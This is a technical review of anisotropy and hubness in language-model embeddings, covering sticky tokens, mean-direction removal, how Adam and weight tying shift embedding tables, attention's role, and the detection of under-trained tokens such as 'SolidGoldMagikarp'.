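A text near the axis has an advantage in search, because a higher $a_x$ raises its similarity to every other text. A point that is among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others is called a hub. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbors of the others, using random data and 50 real datasets. The average count is always $k$, but the counts can be very uneven.

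They drew 10,000 points with coordinates between 0 and 1 and calculated the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few points have very high counts. With ordinary distance, skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in twenty and 5.45 in a hundred. Skewness also generally rose with dimension in the real datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

The reason lies in how distances add up. If $c$ is the center of the data, the squared distance between two points is

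$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x-c\|^2 + \|y-c\|^2 - 2\,(x-c)\cdot(y-c)$$

A point $x$ near the center has a small first term, which brings it closer to every $y$. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because 10,000 points are so densely packed that each has others right beside it. In a hundred dimensions no point has such close neighbors and all distances are nearly equal, so a small reduction in the distance to every $y$ often determines which point is nearest.

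Radovanović and colleagues found that with cosine distance, hubs appeared among points with coordinates between 0 and 1 but not among points drawn from a normal distribution centered on the origin. The normally distributed points have no shared direction, while the others do because all their coordinates are positive. In many dimensions, two points with such positive coordinates have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, almost the same as two tokens in e5-base. This suggests that a shared direction helps produce hubs under cosine similarity.

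*HypRAG* (2026) reports severe cases in a text search of 100,000 passages with 6,980 real queries, each returning ten results. When the model averaged the final token vectors, 74.30% of the passages never appeared in any result. When it used only the vector of a control symbol, 97.45% never appeared. The queries return only 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages must go unused, and random choice would leave out about half. Both methods left out far more than that, particularly the second.

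Not every hub comes from the center of the cone. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that popular topics form dense regions that crowd niche topics out of search results. A token or text that is close to everything is also not necessarily faulty. In image search, *NeighborRetr* (2025) separates bad hubs from good ones, such as an image that correctly matches many captions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) likewise questions whether hubs are always a nuisance.

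A text exactly on the axis would also be an unusual hub, because it has no $r$ and so matches no topic in particular. In Sentence-T5-base, its similarity to a query would be 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the average unrelated text and 0.9 for a genuine match. Sticky tokens of this kind should therefore fill the lower places in a list of results more often than they displace the best answer.

### Removing the shared direction

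If sticky tokens act through the shared direction, deleting that direction should weaken them. The simplest method is to subtract $\mu$ from every embedding and rescale the result to length 1. Ren and colleagues preferred a variant that removes whatever part of each embedding lies along the axis:

$$v' = \frac{v - (v \cdot \hat{\mu})\,\hat{\mu}}{\|v - (v \cdot \hat{\mu})\,\hat{\mu}\|}$$

After this step, every text has $a = 0$, so a token can no longer have an effect by increasing $a$. Whitening is a stronger method that stretches and shrinks the space until the embeddings vary equally in all directions.

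Removing the axis improved classification in 29 of the 38 models and significantly harmed it in none. The benefit tended to be larger in models with a longer mean (a correlation of 0.72), although Ren and colleagues had deliberately added models with long means to their sample. They also compared the methods across all tasks in five models:

| Model | Length of mean | Axis removed | Random direction removed | Whitened |
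|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | 0.00 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | −0.01 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.64 |

The figures are changes in the average score, in percentage points. The mean direction clearly differs from a random one, but removing it adds less than one point, and whitening made every model worse. If the cone were a serious defect, removing it should have helped more, and whitening should have helped most. The harm from whitening suggests that some of the unevenness carries useful information.

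Removing the axis worsened search results in both Sentence-T5 models that Ren and colleagues tested. Position along the axis therefore seems to help these models rank texts, and a token that disturbed it could harm search for that reason alone. This would fit the sharp fall in Sentence-T5-base's search scores when Chen and colleagues added sticky tokens.

Research on hubs also gives reason to doubt that a shared mean is the whole problem. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that, in searches between text and images, removing the mean (centering) works less well than giving each candidate a weight that offsets its popularity (scaling).

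Neither line of research inserted sticky tokens, but the two readings of "lucrarea" predict different results if someone did. If the token mainly increases a text's $a$, removing the axis should restore much of the original pattern of similarities, because the weakened $r$ keeps its direction and the final rescaling restores its full length. If the token has replaced the text's content, $r$ itself has changed, and removing the axis would not restore any of the pattern.

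### When crowding does harm

Gao and colleagues asked why some studies find that crowded embeddings harm search and others don't. They first observed that the models they compared differ greatly in crowding but perform about equally well. On two collections of sentences, the average distance between embeddings (one minus their cosine similarity) was around 0.2 in e5-large, 0.6 in bge-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet.

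To bring each model's embeddings closer together, they then repeated each sentence in a list up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed it, or joined it to randomly chosen sentences. All three methods worked. On abstracts of scientific papers, random joining reduced the average distance between embeddings by about three times as much as repetition did.

To measure the effect on search, Gao and colleagues used 1,000 of the original sentences as queries and checked whether each query's nearest neighbor was the same in the altered collection as in the original. Repeating sentences almost never changed the nearest neighbor. Joining them with other sentences left it unchanged for only about 70% of queries, and for fewer as the texts grew longer. The researchers conclude that crowding is harmful mainly when it comes from mixing different contents in one embedding.

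The comparison is somewhat unfair because part of the drop would occur even in a model with no cone. When each text consists of a sentence and its successors, the same sentence occurs in several texts. A search can reasonably return any of them, but the measure counts only one as correct.

Averaging two unrelated embeddings cancels some of the content in which they differ and keeps what they share, so the average lies closer to the shared direction than either of them. In Sentence-T5-base, an equal blend of two unrelated sentence embeddings would have an average similarity of about 0.76 to other sentence embeddings, compared with 0.71 for each alone. Adding any unrelated token should therefore raise a text's average similarity to other texts at first. If the token then comes to determine the whole embedding, and its own embedding is no closer to the shared direction than an ordinary sentence's,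 the average similarity should fall back to 0.71. This rise and fall would fit Chen and colleagues' remark that the movement is not always steady.

Copies of a sticky token repeat one another, as in the harmless case, but are unrelated to the text, as in the harmful one. Whether they damage a search should depend on how much of the original $r$ survives. That amount cannot be inferred from crowding alone, which may be why sticky tokens harmed Sentence-T5-base much more than e5-base, although the two models' mean vectors are equally long.

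### Why "lucrarea" and not "and"?

A direction shared by all embeddings explains how the same shift can affect every text, but not why only certain tokens cause that shift. For example, "lucrarea" has a strong effect and "and" does not, even though the same model processes both and its embeddings lie in the same cone.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the average similarity between token embeddings in the input tables of six recent language models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The average was between 0.01 and 0.13 in five of them and 0.45 in the smallest. These are not embedding models, but they show that a network's input table can have almost no cone. Chen and colleagues found much higher averages for tokens that had passed through every layer. A token's place in the cone may therefore depend largely on what the layers do to it.

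A close match with the shared direction does not seem to be enough to explain the effect either. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) took eight embedding models built from language models and compared each text embedding with the original language model's output vectors to see which tokens it resembled most. Before the conversion to an embedding model, the closest tokens included many words such as "and" and "the", whatever the text was about. Afterwards, they were mostly words related to the text.

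The conversion mainly changed the first principal component, the direction that accounts for the largest share of the embeddings, and reduced it in most of the models Nie and colleagues studied. Ren and colleagues found that this component is practically the same as the mean direction in models with a long mean, provided the mean has not been subtracted first. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that common function words lie close to a language model's shared direction. This closeness does not seem to be enough to make a token sticky, because "and", a common function word, has little effect in Sentence-T5-base. The comparison is indirect, since Nie and colleagues did not study T5.

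A shared direction also explains less about classifiers. A classifier typically scores each label by taking the dot product of the text's final vector with a separate vector for that label. The most efficient way to change "positive" to "negative" is to move the text's vector along the difference between those two label vectors, which need not resemble the mean direction. Triggers for a given label may instead have related meanings because of the labelled data.

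In embedding models, tokens probably differ more in strength than in direction. If two tokens in Sentence-T5-base have an average similarity of about 0.8, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the tokens' mean direction, so almost any token points roughly in that direction. But when a model averages its final vectors, a token has more effect on the result if its vector is longer or if it changes the vectors of the tokens around it. Eight copies of "lucrarea" may therefore dominate the average even if eight copies of "and" do not.

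## Why does training give embeddings a shared direction?

Token embeddings start as random vectors that point in all directions and average close to zero. Training gives them a common direction, but researchers disagree about which part of training is responsible. The most direct evidence concerns the table of token embeddings. Sticky tokens act on text embeddings, which a model computes from that table through many layers, so a cause established for the table may not explain sticky tokens.

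### What one prediction does to every token

Let $h$ be the model's final vector, known as the hidden state, and $e_i$ the output vector of token $i$. In models with weight tying, which means one table for both input and output, $e_i$ is also the token's input embedding. If the token that actually comes next is $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -e_t \cdot h + \log \sum_j \exp(e_j \cdot h)$$

The first term contains only the correct token's vector, and its derivative with respect to $e_t$ is $-h$. The second term contains every vector, and its derivative with respect to $e_i$ is $p_i h$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. The gradient on token $i$ is therefore

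$$g_i = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.

Plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, subtracts a small multiple of this gradient. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$ in proportion to $1 - p_t$, and every other vector moves away from $h$ in proportion to its own $p_i$, so a single prediction moves every vector in the vocabulary parallel to $h$.

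### The common enemy

A rare token is the wrong prediction at nearly every position in the training text, so at nearly every position training pushes its vector away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states share a component, these pushes add up, and thousands of rare tokens drift together in the direction opposite to that component. Jun Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2019 for the crowding of embeddings, which they called the "representation degeneration problem".

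Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, developed the idea and called it the common enemy effect. They argued that the embeddings form a cloud shifted away from the origin, rather than a narrow cone, and that subtracting the average vector makes them almost perfectly isotropic. The two descriptions are compatible because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and a cloud whose points spread evenly around its center still fits inside a narrow cone if it is far from the origin.

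Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, call the common enemy account incomplete because it leaves out the size of the pushes. The probabilities add up to one, so the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_i g_i = -\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i\Big)\,h = 0$$

The correct token moves towards $h$ exactly as far as all the other tokens together move away from it. Under plain gradient descent, the mean embedding therefore stays where it started, even though individual tokens move in different directions and by different amounts. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, does not change this.

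### Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens

Developers usually train language models with a different optimiser, Adam. For every number in the table, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, known as the second moment. Each update is

$$\Delta e_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If $v$ were the same for all tokens, it would rescale all the steps equally and they would still cancel.

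In practice $v$ is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. The squared gradient on token $i$ is $(1-p_i)^2h^2$ when the token is correct and $p_i^2h^2$ when it is not. The first case arises as often as the token occurs, and the gradient's size then hardly depends on frequency. For the second case, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average of $p_i^2$ is nearly proportional to frequency. They then measured $v$ directly at ten points in the training of each of three models. A line proportional to token frequency fitted the measurements with an average $R^2$ of 0.85.

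Because Adam divides by the square root of $v$, a token that is 10,000 times rarer takes a step about 100 times larger for the same gradient. This helps the model learn from words it seldom sees, but it also upsets the cancellation. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, of which A is the correct one:

| Token | Frequency | Predicted probability | Unscaled update | Update divided by the root of frequency |
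|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.5h | +0.53h |
| B | 0.09 | 0.3 | −0.3h | −1.00h |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.2h | −2.00h |
| Sum | | | 0 | −2.47h |

The scaled updates sum to about −2.47$h$ before multiplication by the learning rate, so the mean of the three vectors moves away from the hidden state. Most of the shift comes from C, the rarest token.

A lasting drift requires the shifts from many such steps to point the same way, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk do not derive that they do. They do in the example because the model gives C a probability of 0.2 when its frequency is 0.01. If the predicted probabilities instead equal the frequencies and $h$ is the same every time, the scaled updates sum to −0.29$h$ when A comes next, +1.98$h$ when B does and +8.65$h$ when C does. These sums average to zero when weighted by how often each case occurs, because the rare token's few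 large steps towards $h$ cancel its many small steps away.

The mean should therefore drift mainly while the model gives rare tokens too much probability. This happens at the start of training, when a network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability. It continues for tokens that never occur in the training text, since any probability above zero is too high for them. The argument also requires the hidden states to share a common component. If $h$ pointed in a new random direction at each position, the pushes would largely cancel over time. Adam can explain how a small common component becomes a large shift of the embedding table, but not where that component comes from.

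### An optimiser with equal steps

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested their explanation by changing only the step they held responsible. Their variant, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same effective learning rate, so the updates cancel again. The rest of the network still uses standard Adam.

They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 in three sizes (125, 355 and 760 million parameters) on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text. For each of the nine combinations they trained three models with standard Adam and three with Coupled Adam, starting from different random seeds. All the models used weight tying. The averages for the largest models and the most data were:

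| Measure | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean, relative to the average vector length | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Isotropy score (1 is perfectly isotropic) | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of vector length with token frequency (× 100) | −64 | +81 |
| Correlation of cosine similarity with word-similarity ratings (× 100) | 3 | 58 |
| Loss on unseen text | 2.68 | 2.65 |

The shift nearly disappears. The two groups of models differed only in how the optimiser scaled updates to the embedding table, so this is strong evidence that unequal steps cause most of the shift in models of this kind. A run that used gradient descent with momentum for the smallest model's embeddings also supports this, since the relative length of the mean was only 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 under standard Adam.

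The improvement in the isotropy score adds little to this evidence, because the score largely measures the same shift. The score is the smallest value of $\sum_i \exp(c \cdot e_i)$ across a set of unit vectors $c$, divided by the largest, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If all the embeddings lay close to a mean of length $\|\mu\|$, the score would be about $e^{-\|\mu\|}$. In the 760-million-parameter models, the absolute length of the mean was 1.21, so this formula gives 0.30, and the reported score was 0.28. The formula is within 0.03 of the score in all nine combinations trained with standard Adam.

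The isotropy score also depends on the vectors' length. In another test, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk divided Coupled Adam's second moment by 32, which makes the embeddings take larger steps. The score dropped to 0.01, although the mean's relative length was only 0.06. The relative length is therefore more informative.

Embeddings can have a mean of zero and still have a high average cosine similarity, because cosine ignores length and a few long vectors could balance thousands of short ones that point the other way. Under Coupled Adam, frequent tokens have the longest vectors, as the correlation of +81 indicates, and few tokens in any vocabulary are frequent. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not report the average cosine similarity, which would show whether this happened.

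Under standard Adam, rare tokens tend to have longer embedding vectors, while under Coupled Adam frequent tokens do. This reversal also matters for universal tokens, because it shows that the length of a token's embedding depends partly on the optimiser, not only on how often the token occurs.

### A shift that returns in larger models

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained larger models with a more modern architecture on a different text dataset. Because of computing costs, they ran each setting only once.

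| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative length of the mean, standard Adam | Relative length of the mean, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Coupled Adam again removed most of the shift, but what remained grew with the size of the model and the amount of training. Unequal steps cannot explain the remaining shift, since the steps were equal. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect weight tying, though they did not test this. A tied table also receives gradients from its use at the input, and those gradients need not cancel.

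Removing most of the shift made little difference to the models' predictions. With the two smaller amounts of text, Coupled Adam gave a slightly higher loss than standard Adam (2.448 against 2.433, and 2.273 against 2.257). With four times as much text, its loss was lower by 0.001 and 0.002. Language models can apparently predict text about equally well with or without a shifted embedding table, so training on next-token prediction does little to correct the shift once it exists.

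Other research supports the link with rare tokens. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Yu and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that the gradients on rare tokens cause the crowding. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked token embeddings across successive saved versions of several models after the early phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, rare tokens strayed farther from their own average position than frequent ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the logarithm of frequency and the average distance. Larger steps for rare tokens would produce this pattern, but Bernas and colleagues interpret the result geometrically and did not vary the optimiser.

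The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, with correlations of about −0.2 in the smaller model and +0.1 in the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this is because EuroBERT learns by filling in hidden tokens, with half of the text hidden at a time, and because its developers balanced the languages in its training data. Either difference could change which tokens receive large updates.

### Open models measured in 2026

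In May 2026, Shravan measured average similarities in the input embedding tables of six open models from 2024 and 2025. The results suggest that many current models have little of this shift.

| Model | Separate input and output tables? | Length of the mean vector | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | yes | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | listed as shared | 21.99 | 0.05 |
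| Gemma-3-1B | no | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| SmolLM2-135M | no | 2.18 | 0.45 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That comparison uses the absolute length of the mean embedding, which depends on the scale of the whole embedding table. The model's average cosine similarity of 0.05 is unremarkable, so its large mean must come from very long vectors.

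SmolLM2-135M is the real exception, with an average similarity of 0.45. Shravan attributes this to the model's small size and limited training, which may not have fully separated the tokens. Limited training is an unlikely reason, because random vectors start with an average similarity near zero, so a barely trained embedding table should have a low value. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's 125-million-parameter models, the relative length of the mean rose with the amount of training text, from 0.67 to 0.75 to 0.82. Shravan also lists two trillion training tokens for both SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-1B, but Gemma-3-1B's average similarity is only 0.06. Small size fits the data better. SmolLM2-135M's average similarity corresponds to a relative mean length of about 0.67, close to that of the 125-million-parameter models trained with standard Adam.

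The two models with separate input and output tables have the lowest averages, which is consistent with weight tying contributing to the shift. They are also among the largest of the six, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tying. Shravan also measured only the input tables. When the tables are separate, the gradients derived above act on the output table, and an input vector changes only when its own token appears in the text. A model could therefore have a centered input table and a strongly shifted output table.

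Shravan also cites Lopardo and colleagues (2026), who found that tied tables resemble the output tables of comparable models more than their input tables. They attribute this to stronger gradients from the output early in training. If they are right, the common enemy effect and Adam's scaling affect the input embeddings mainly through the shared table.

### Does attention create the direction itself?

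Rare tokens cannot be the only cause of crowding, or anisotropy, if it also appears in models without a vocabulary of words. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested models that read single characters or bytes by averaging the cosine similarity of random pairs of hidden vectors at each layer. Every model had clear anisotropy in at least one layer, and those that both read and predicted characters or bytes seemed to have more of it than the others.

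This result weakens the rare-word explanation but does not rule out unequal step sizes as a cause. Bytes and characters also differ greatly in frequency, so Adam would still take larger steps for the rare bytes in a byte-level model.

Crowding also occurs in speech and image models. In three families of speech models, the average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Several image transformers were anisotropic, while most image networks built from convolutions, an older design without attention, were not. Grammar cannot account for the crowding in image models, though Bernas and colleagues discuss it as a possible cause because syntax can occupy prominent directions in a language model.

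Godey and colleagues then looked for a mechanism by adding the same vector to every input of a single transformer block with random, untrained weights, to imitate a shift of the embeddings. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were, whatever the size of the added vector. A large enough shift also made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. So even an untrained network tends mildly towards a common direction, which could supply the small common component in the hidden states that the Adam account requires.

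To study training, Godey and colleagues examined published checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models. In almost every attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer), the average query and the average key came to point in either the same or opposite directions. Their dot products grew, and attention became sharper in all layers. They propose that models need sharp attention and that the drift of queries and keys helps produce it.

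The larger dot product between the two averages cannot sharpen attention by itself. Write a query as the average query $\bar{q}$ plus a remainder $q'$, and the key of token $j$ as the average key $\bar{k}$ plus a remainder $k'_j$. The attention score is then

$$q \cdot k_j = q \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot k'_j + q' \cdot k'_j$$

The first term on the right, which includes the product of the averages, is the same for every token $j$, so softmax ignores it. Only the second and third terms affect the weights. The second, $\bar{q} \cdot k'_j$, does not depend on the particular query, so it raises the weight of certain tokens at every position. A longer average query strengthens this preference. A common direction inside attention can therefore favor some tokens regardless of the surrounding text, which a shift of the embeddings alone does not do.

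Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows these factors are correlated but does not establish causes, and that sharp attention might arise without any drift. Their experiments with an untrained block do not show what happens in training, and the MultiBERT checkpoints cannot show whether the drift causes sharper attention or results from it. The Coupled Adam experiments provide firmer evidence because they change one suspected cause and measure the result, though only for the token embedding table.

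The word "inherent" in their title is also too strong, because one of the image transformers they tested, MiT, was close to isotropic. Machina and Mercer replied in 2024 with *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, the paper found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the absence of weight tying. These exceptions show that a transformer can avoid the crowding, but attention may still encourage it.

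Bernas and colleagues describe one way a slight preference for some directions could grow. They identified the main directions of variation in a model's activations during training and found that considerably more of the gradient fell along them than along an equal number of control directions. Training seems to push hardest in directions that the model already uses heavily. This is related to the shift of the mean but distinct from it, because a handful of directions can dominate even if the mean is zero.

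### From the token table to text embeddings

Text embeddings can have a strong shared direction even if the token embedding table has almost none. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the average similarity between random words from different sentences at each layer of two Llama models and several adapted versions of them. In all the Llama models, the similarity rose sharply at the second layer and then fell back. It stayed fairly stable in the middle layers, and in most versions it rose again towards the end. Much of the similarity therefore arises within the network, after the model looks up the token embeddings.

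The adapted versions separate some of the steps by which developers turn a language model into an embedding model. A standard language model lets each token draw only on earlier ones. One version also allowed attention to later tokens, after a short period of training on hidden words. This increased the average similarity in every layer of the smaller model. (The paper's conclusion says that it increased isotropy, which contradicts the reported results and is probably a slip.)

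Contrastive training on top of this change reduced the average similarity, especially in the later layers, when it was unsupervised, meaning it used no labelled pairs of texts. Supervised contrastive training, which uses labelled pairs, produced the highest similarity of any version, but the supervised versions generally did best on tests of how well the vectors capture word meaning. As with Coupled Adam, average similarity was a poor guide to how well a model works.

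It may seem odd that contrastive training can strengthen the cone, since it is meant to separate unrelated texts. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, however. In practice, developers first divide each similarity by a small constant called the temperature:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the similarity between a text and its true partner, the sum covers the partner and all the unrelated texts in the batch, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Adding the same amount to every similarity does not change the loss.

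Suppose the true partner has a similarity of 0.95 and each of 999 unrelated texts has a similarity of 0.85. At a temperature of 0.01, the partner gets a probability of about 96%, so training does little to push the unrelated texts farther away. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give the partner a probability of only about 0.1%, and training would keep pushing the texts apart. The temperature could therefore help explain why some embedding models have a much narrower cone than others.

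Feng and colleagues measured the vectors of individual words rather than embeddings of whole texts. Their results do not fully agree with those of Nie and colleagues, who found that conversion to an embedding model usually weakened the largest shared component. The two groups studied different models and used different measures. Contrastive training evidently does not have one fixed effect on the cone, and the choice of training pairs and temperature may matter as much as the objective.

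For sticky tokens, the layers and the contrastive stage therefore matter at least as much as the optimiser's effect on the embedding table. Adam could still contribute indirectly, because in a tied model it pushes the vectors of rare tokens farther from the origin, and the first layer takes those vectors as input. Whether this gives a rare token more influence on the final text embedding depends on the later layers, and none of these studies traced a displaced token that far.

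## Do rare tokens or frequent tokens have more influence?

Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens, so in some models rare tokens have the longest embedding vectors. This might suggest that rare tokens have the most influence on what a model does, and some of the strangest known behavior comes from tokens that rarely appeared in training. Research on reward models suggests the opposite, because these models tend to score common words higher than rare ones. The findings can both be correct because they concern different models and different effects.

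### How a token misses its training

A tokenizer adds a token when a sequence of characters appears often enough in the text used to build it, and a single unusual document can supply enough repetitions. Land and Bartolo traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a family of programming models whose developers published the tokenizer's training data. One document illustrated the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating a long string of Latin placeholder text, which put several long pieces of the string into the vocabulary. A file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, added Swiss German words. If developers leave such documents out of the model's training text, the tokens stay in the vocabulary, but the model has no examples to learn them from.

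Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments behind. To build the username "TheNitromeFan" as one token, the algorithm must first create "TheNitrome". Once the longer token exists, it replaces nearly every occurrence of the shorter one. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* cites work from 2026 that found that about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers are such leftovers. Other tokens cannot occur in valid text. Some vocabularies have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, although UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses the eleven highest values.

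What happens to the vector of an unseen token depends on whether the model has separate input and output tables. In a separate input table, only weight decay can change it. This is a common training rule that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step:

$$e_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the vector loses 95% of its length in 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value.

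In an output table, the common enemy effect pushes the vectors of all unseen tokens away from the hidden states, so they come to point in a similar direction. In a model that uses the same table for input and output, this push also changes the tokens' input vectors.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the effects of such tokens by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT models (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). They looked up the token closest to the center of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but kept finding the same few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which usually belonged to a different cluster.

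When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. They classed 241 of the 374 as merely confusing, because the model completed a fragment to a familiar word, such as "bsite" to "website". The other 133 led to evasions, insults, unrelated words or invented spellings.

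Sometimes the model replaced one faulty token with another. It brought up "SpaceEngineers", which is also on the list, when asked to repeat "EStreamFrame" or "GoldMagikarp". This could be because the vectors of these tokens are so similar that the model can't reliably distinguish them.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer's training text included material from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads that developers later left out of the model's training text. They called this a possible, partial explanation, but evidence from other models has since made it much stronger.

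### Near the center or far from it?

Rumbelow and Watkins also reported that many of the faulty tokens were among those closest to the average of all token embeddings. They had no good argument for why this should be so, and they noted in a footnote that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the same kind of token instead tends to be as far from the average as possible.

Their distances for GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, suggest one reason. The 28 tokens closest to the average embedding were all between 0.062 and 0.064 away from it, while the fiftieth was 0.145 away. We would expect such similar distances if the 28 vectors had barely changed from a tiny starting value or had decayed almost to zero, because each would then be about as far from the average embedding as the origin is. GPT-J has separate input and output embedding tables, so unseen tokens can stay near the origin.

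Rumbelow and Watkins considered and rejected the idea that the tokens were closest to the origin. They seem to have tested it on the smallest GPT-2 model, because they mention a space of 768 dimensions. GPT-2 has a single shared table, in which neither the unseen tokens nor the average stays near the origin. The unseen tokens could therefore end up near the average in one GPT-2 model and far beyond it in another, as the reports suggest.

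A central position would also explain the odd clusters. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the members of a cluster can all be far from its center, while a token near the average is fairly close to the center of every cluster. That token can then be the closest token to the centers of many clusters, although it can belong to only one. This makes it a hub for the same reason as the points near the middle of Radovanović and colleagues' data.

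Some people also object to reading much into a token's position. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) summarises a long web-forum debate in which some participants doubted that distance validly measures similarity in such spaces. If they are right, the tokens' apparent similarity to so many others is partly a product of the method. In a comment on *Mapping the semantic void*, a later forum post about the same embeddings, DaemonicSigil argues that the average embedding is not important for describing how the model represents the world. This seems right, because no step in a transformer measures how far a token is from the average embedding. The position is therefore better read as a result of the token's history than as the cause of its effects.

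### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo used these traces to find under-trained tokens without access to the training text. For models with separate tables, their indicator is the length of the input embedding, which should be unusually small. For models with a shared table, they start from a set $R$ of entries that are almost certainly untrained, such as reserved placeholders, and average their output vectors:

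$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i$$

They then rank every token by its cosine distance from this average. The smaller the distance, the more the token resembles the untrained ones.

The indicator only produces a shortlist, so Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens that look least trained with three repetitive prompts that should make almost any token easy to predict. One prompt shows a device that repeats its input again and again. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in all three.

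They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers could supply each token's training count. The indicators tracked these counts closely over ten orders of magnitude, which shows that the indicators measure frequency for all tokens, not just the rarest. When they tested 49,575 tokens instead of only the 993 on the shortlist, 191 failed, and 175 of these were on the shortlist.

Their counts for models that share a tokenizer are good evidence that mismatched data is a main cause:

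| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the model's training data, and almost every token received enough training. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but different training data, and it has more than ten times as many under-trained tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" appears normal in the GPT-2 models but fails in GPT-J and Phi-2. This comparison is less exact, because Land and Bartolo had to use a different indicator for GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output embeddings.

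Larger models also often have fewer under-trained tokens. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, although they share a vocabulary. Command R has 306, while the larger Command R+ has 75. Llama 2 is an exception, with 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 32 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models may learn more from a few examples, or their developers may have trained them on more text.

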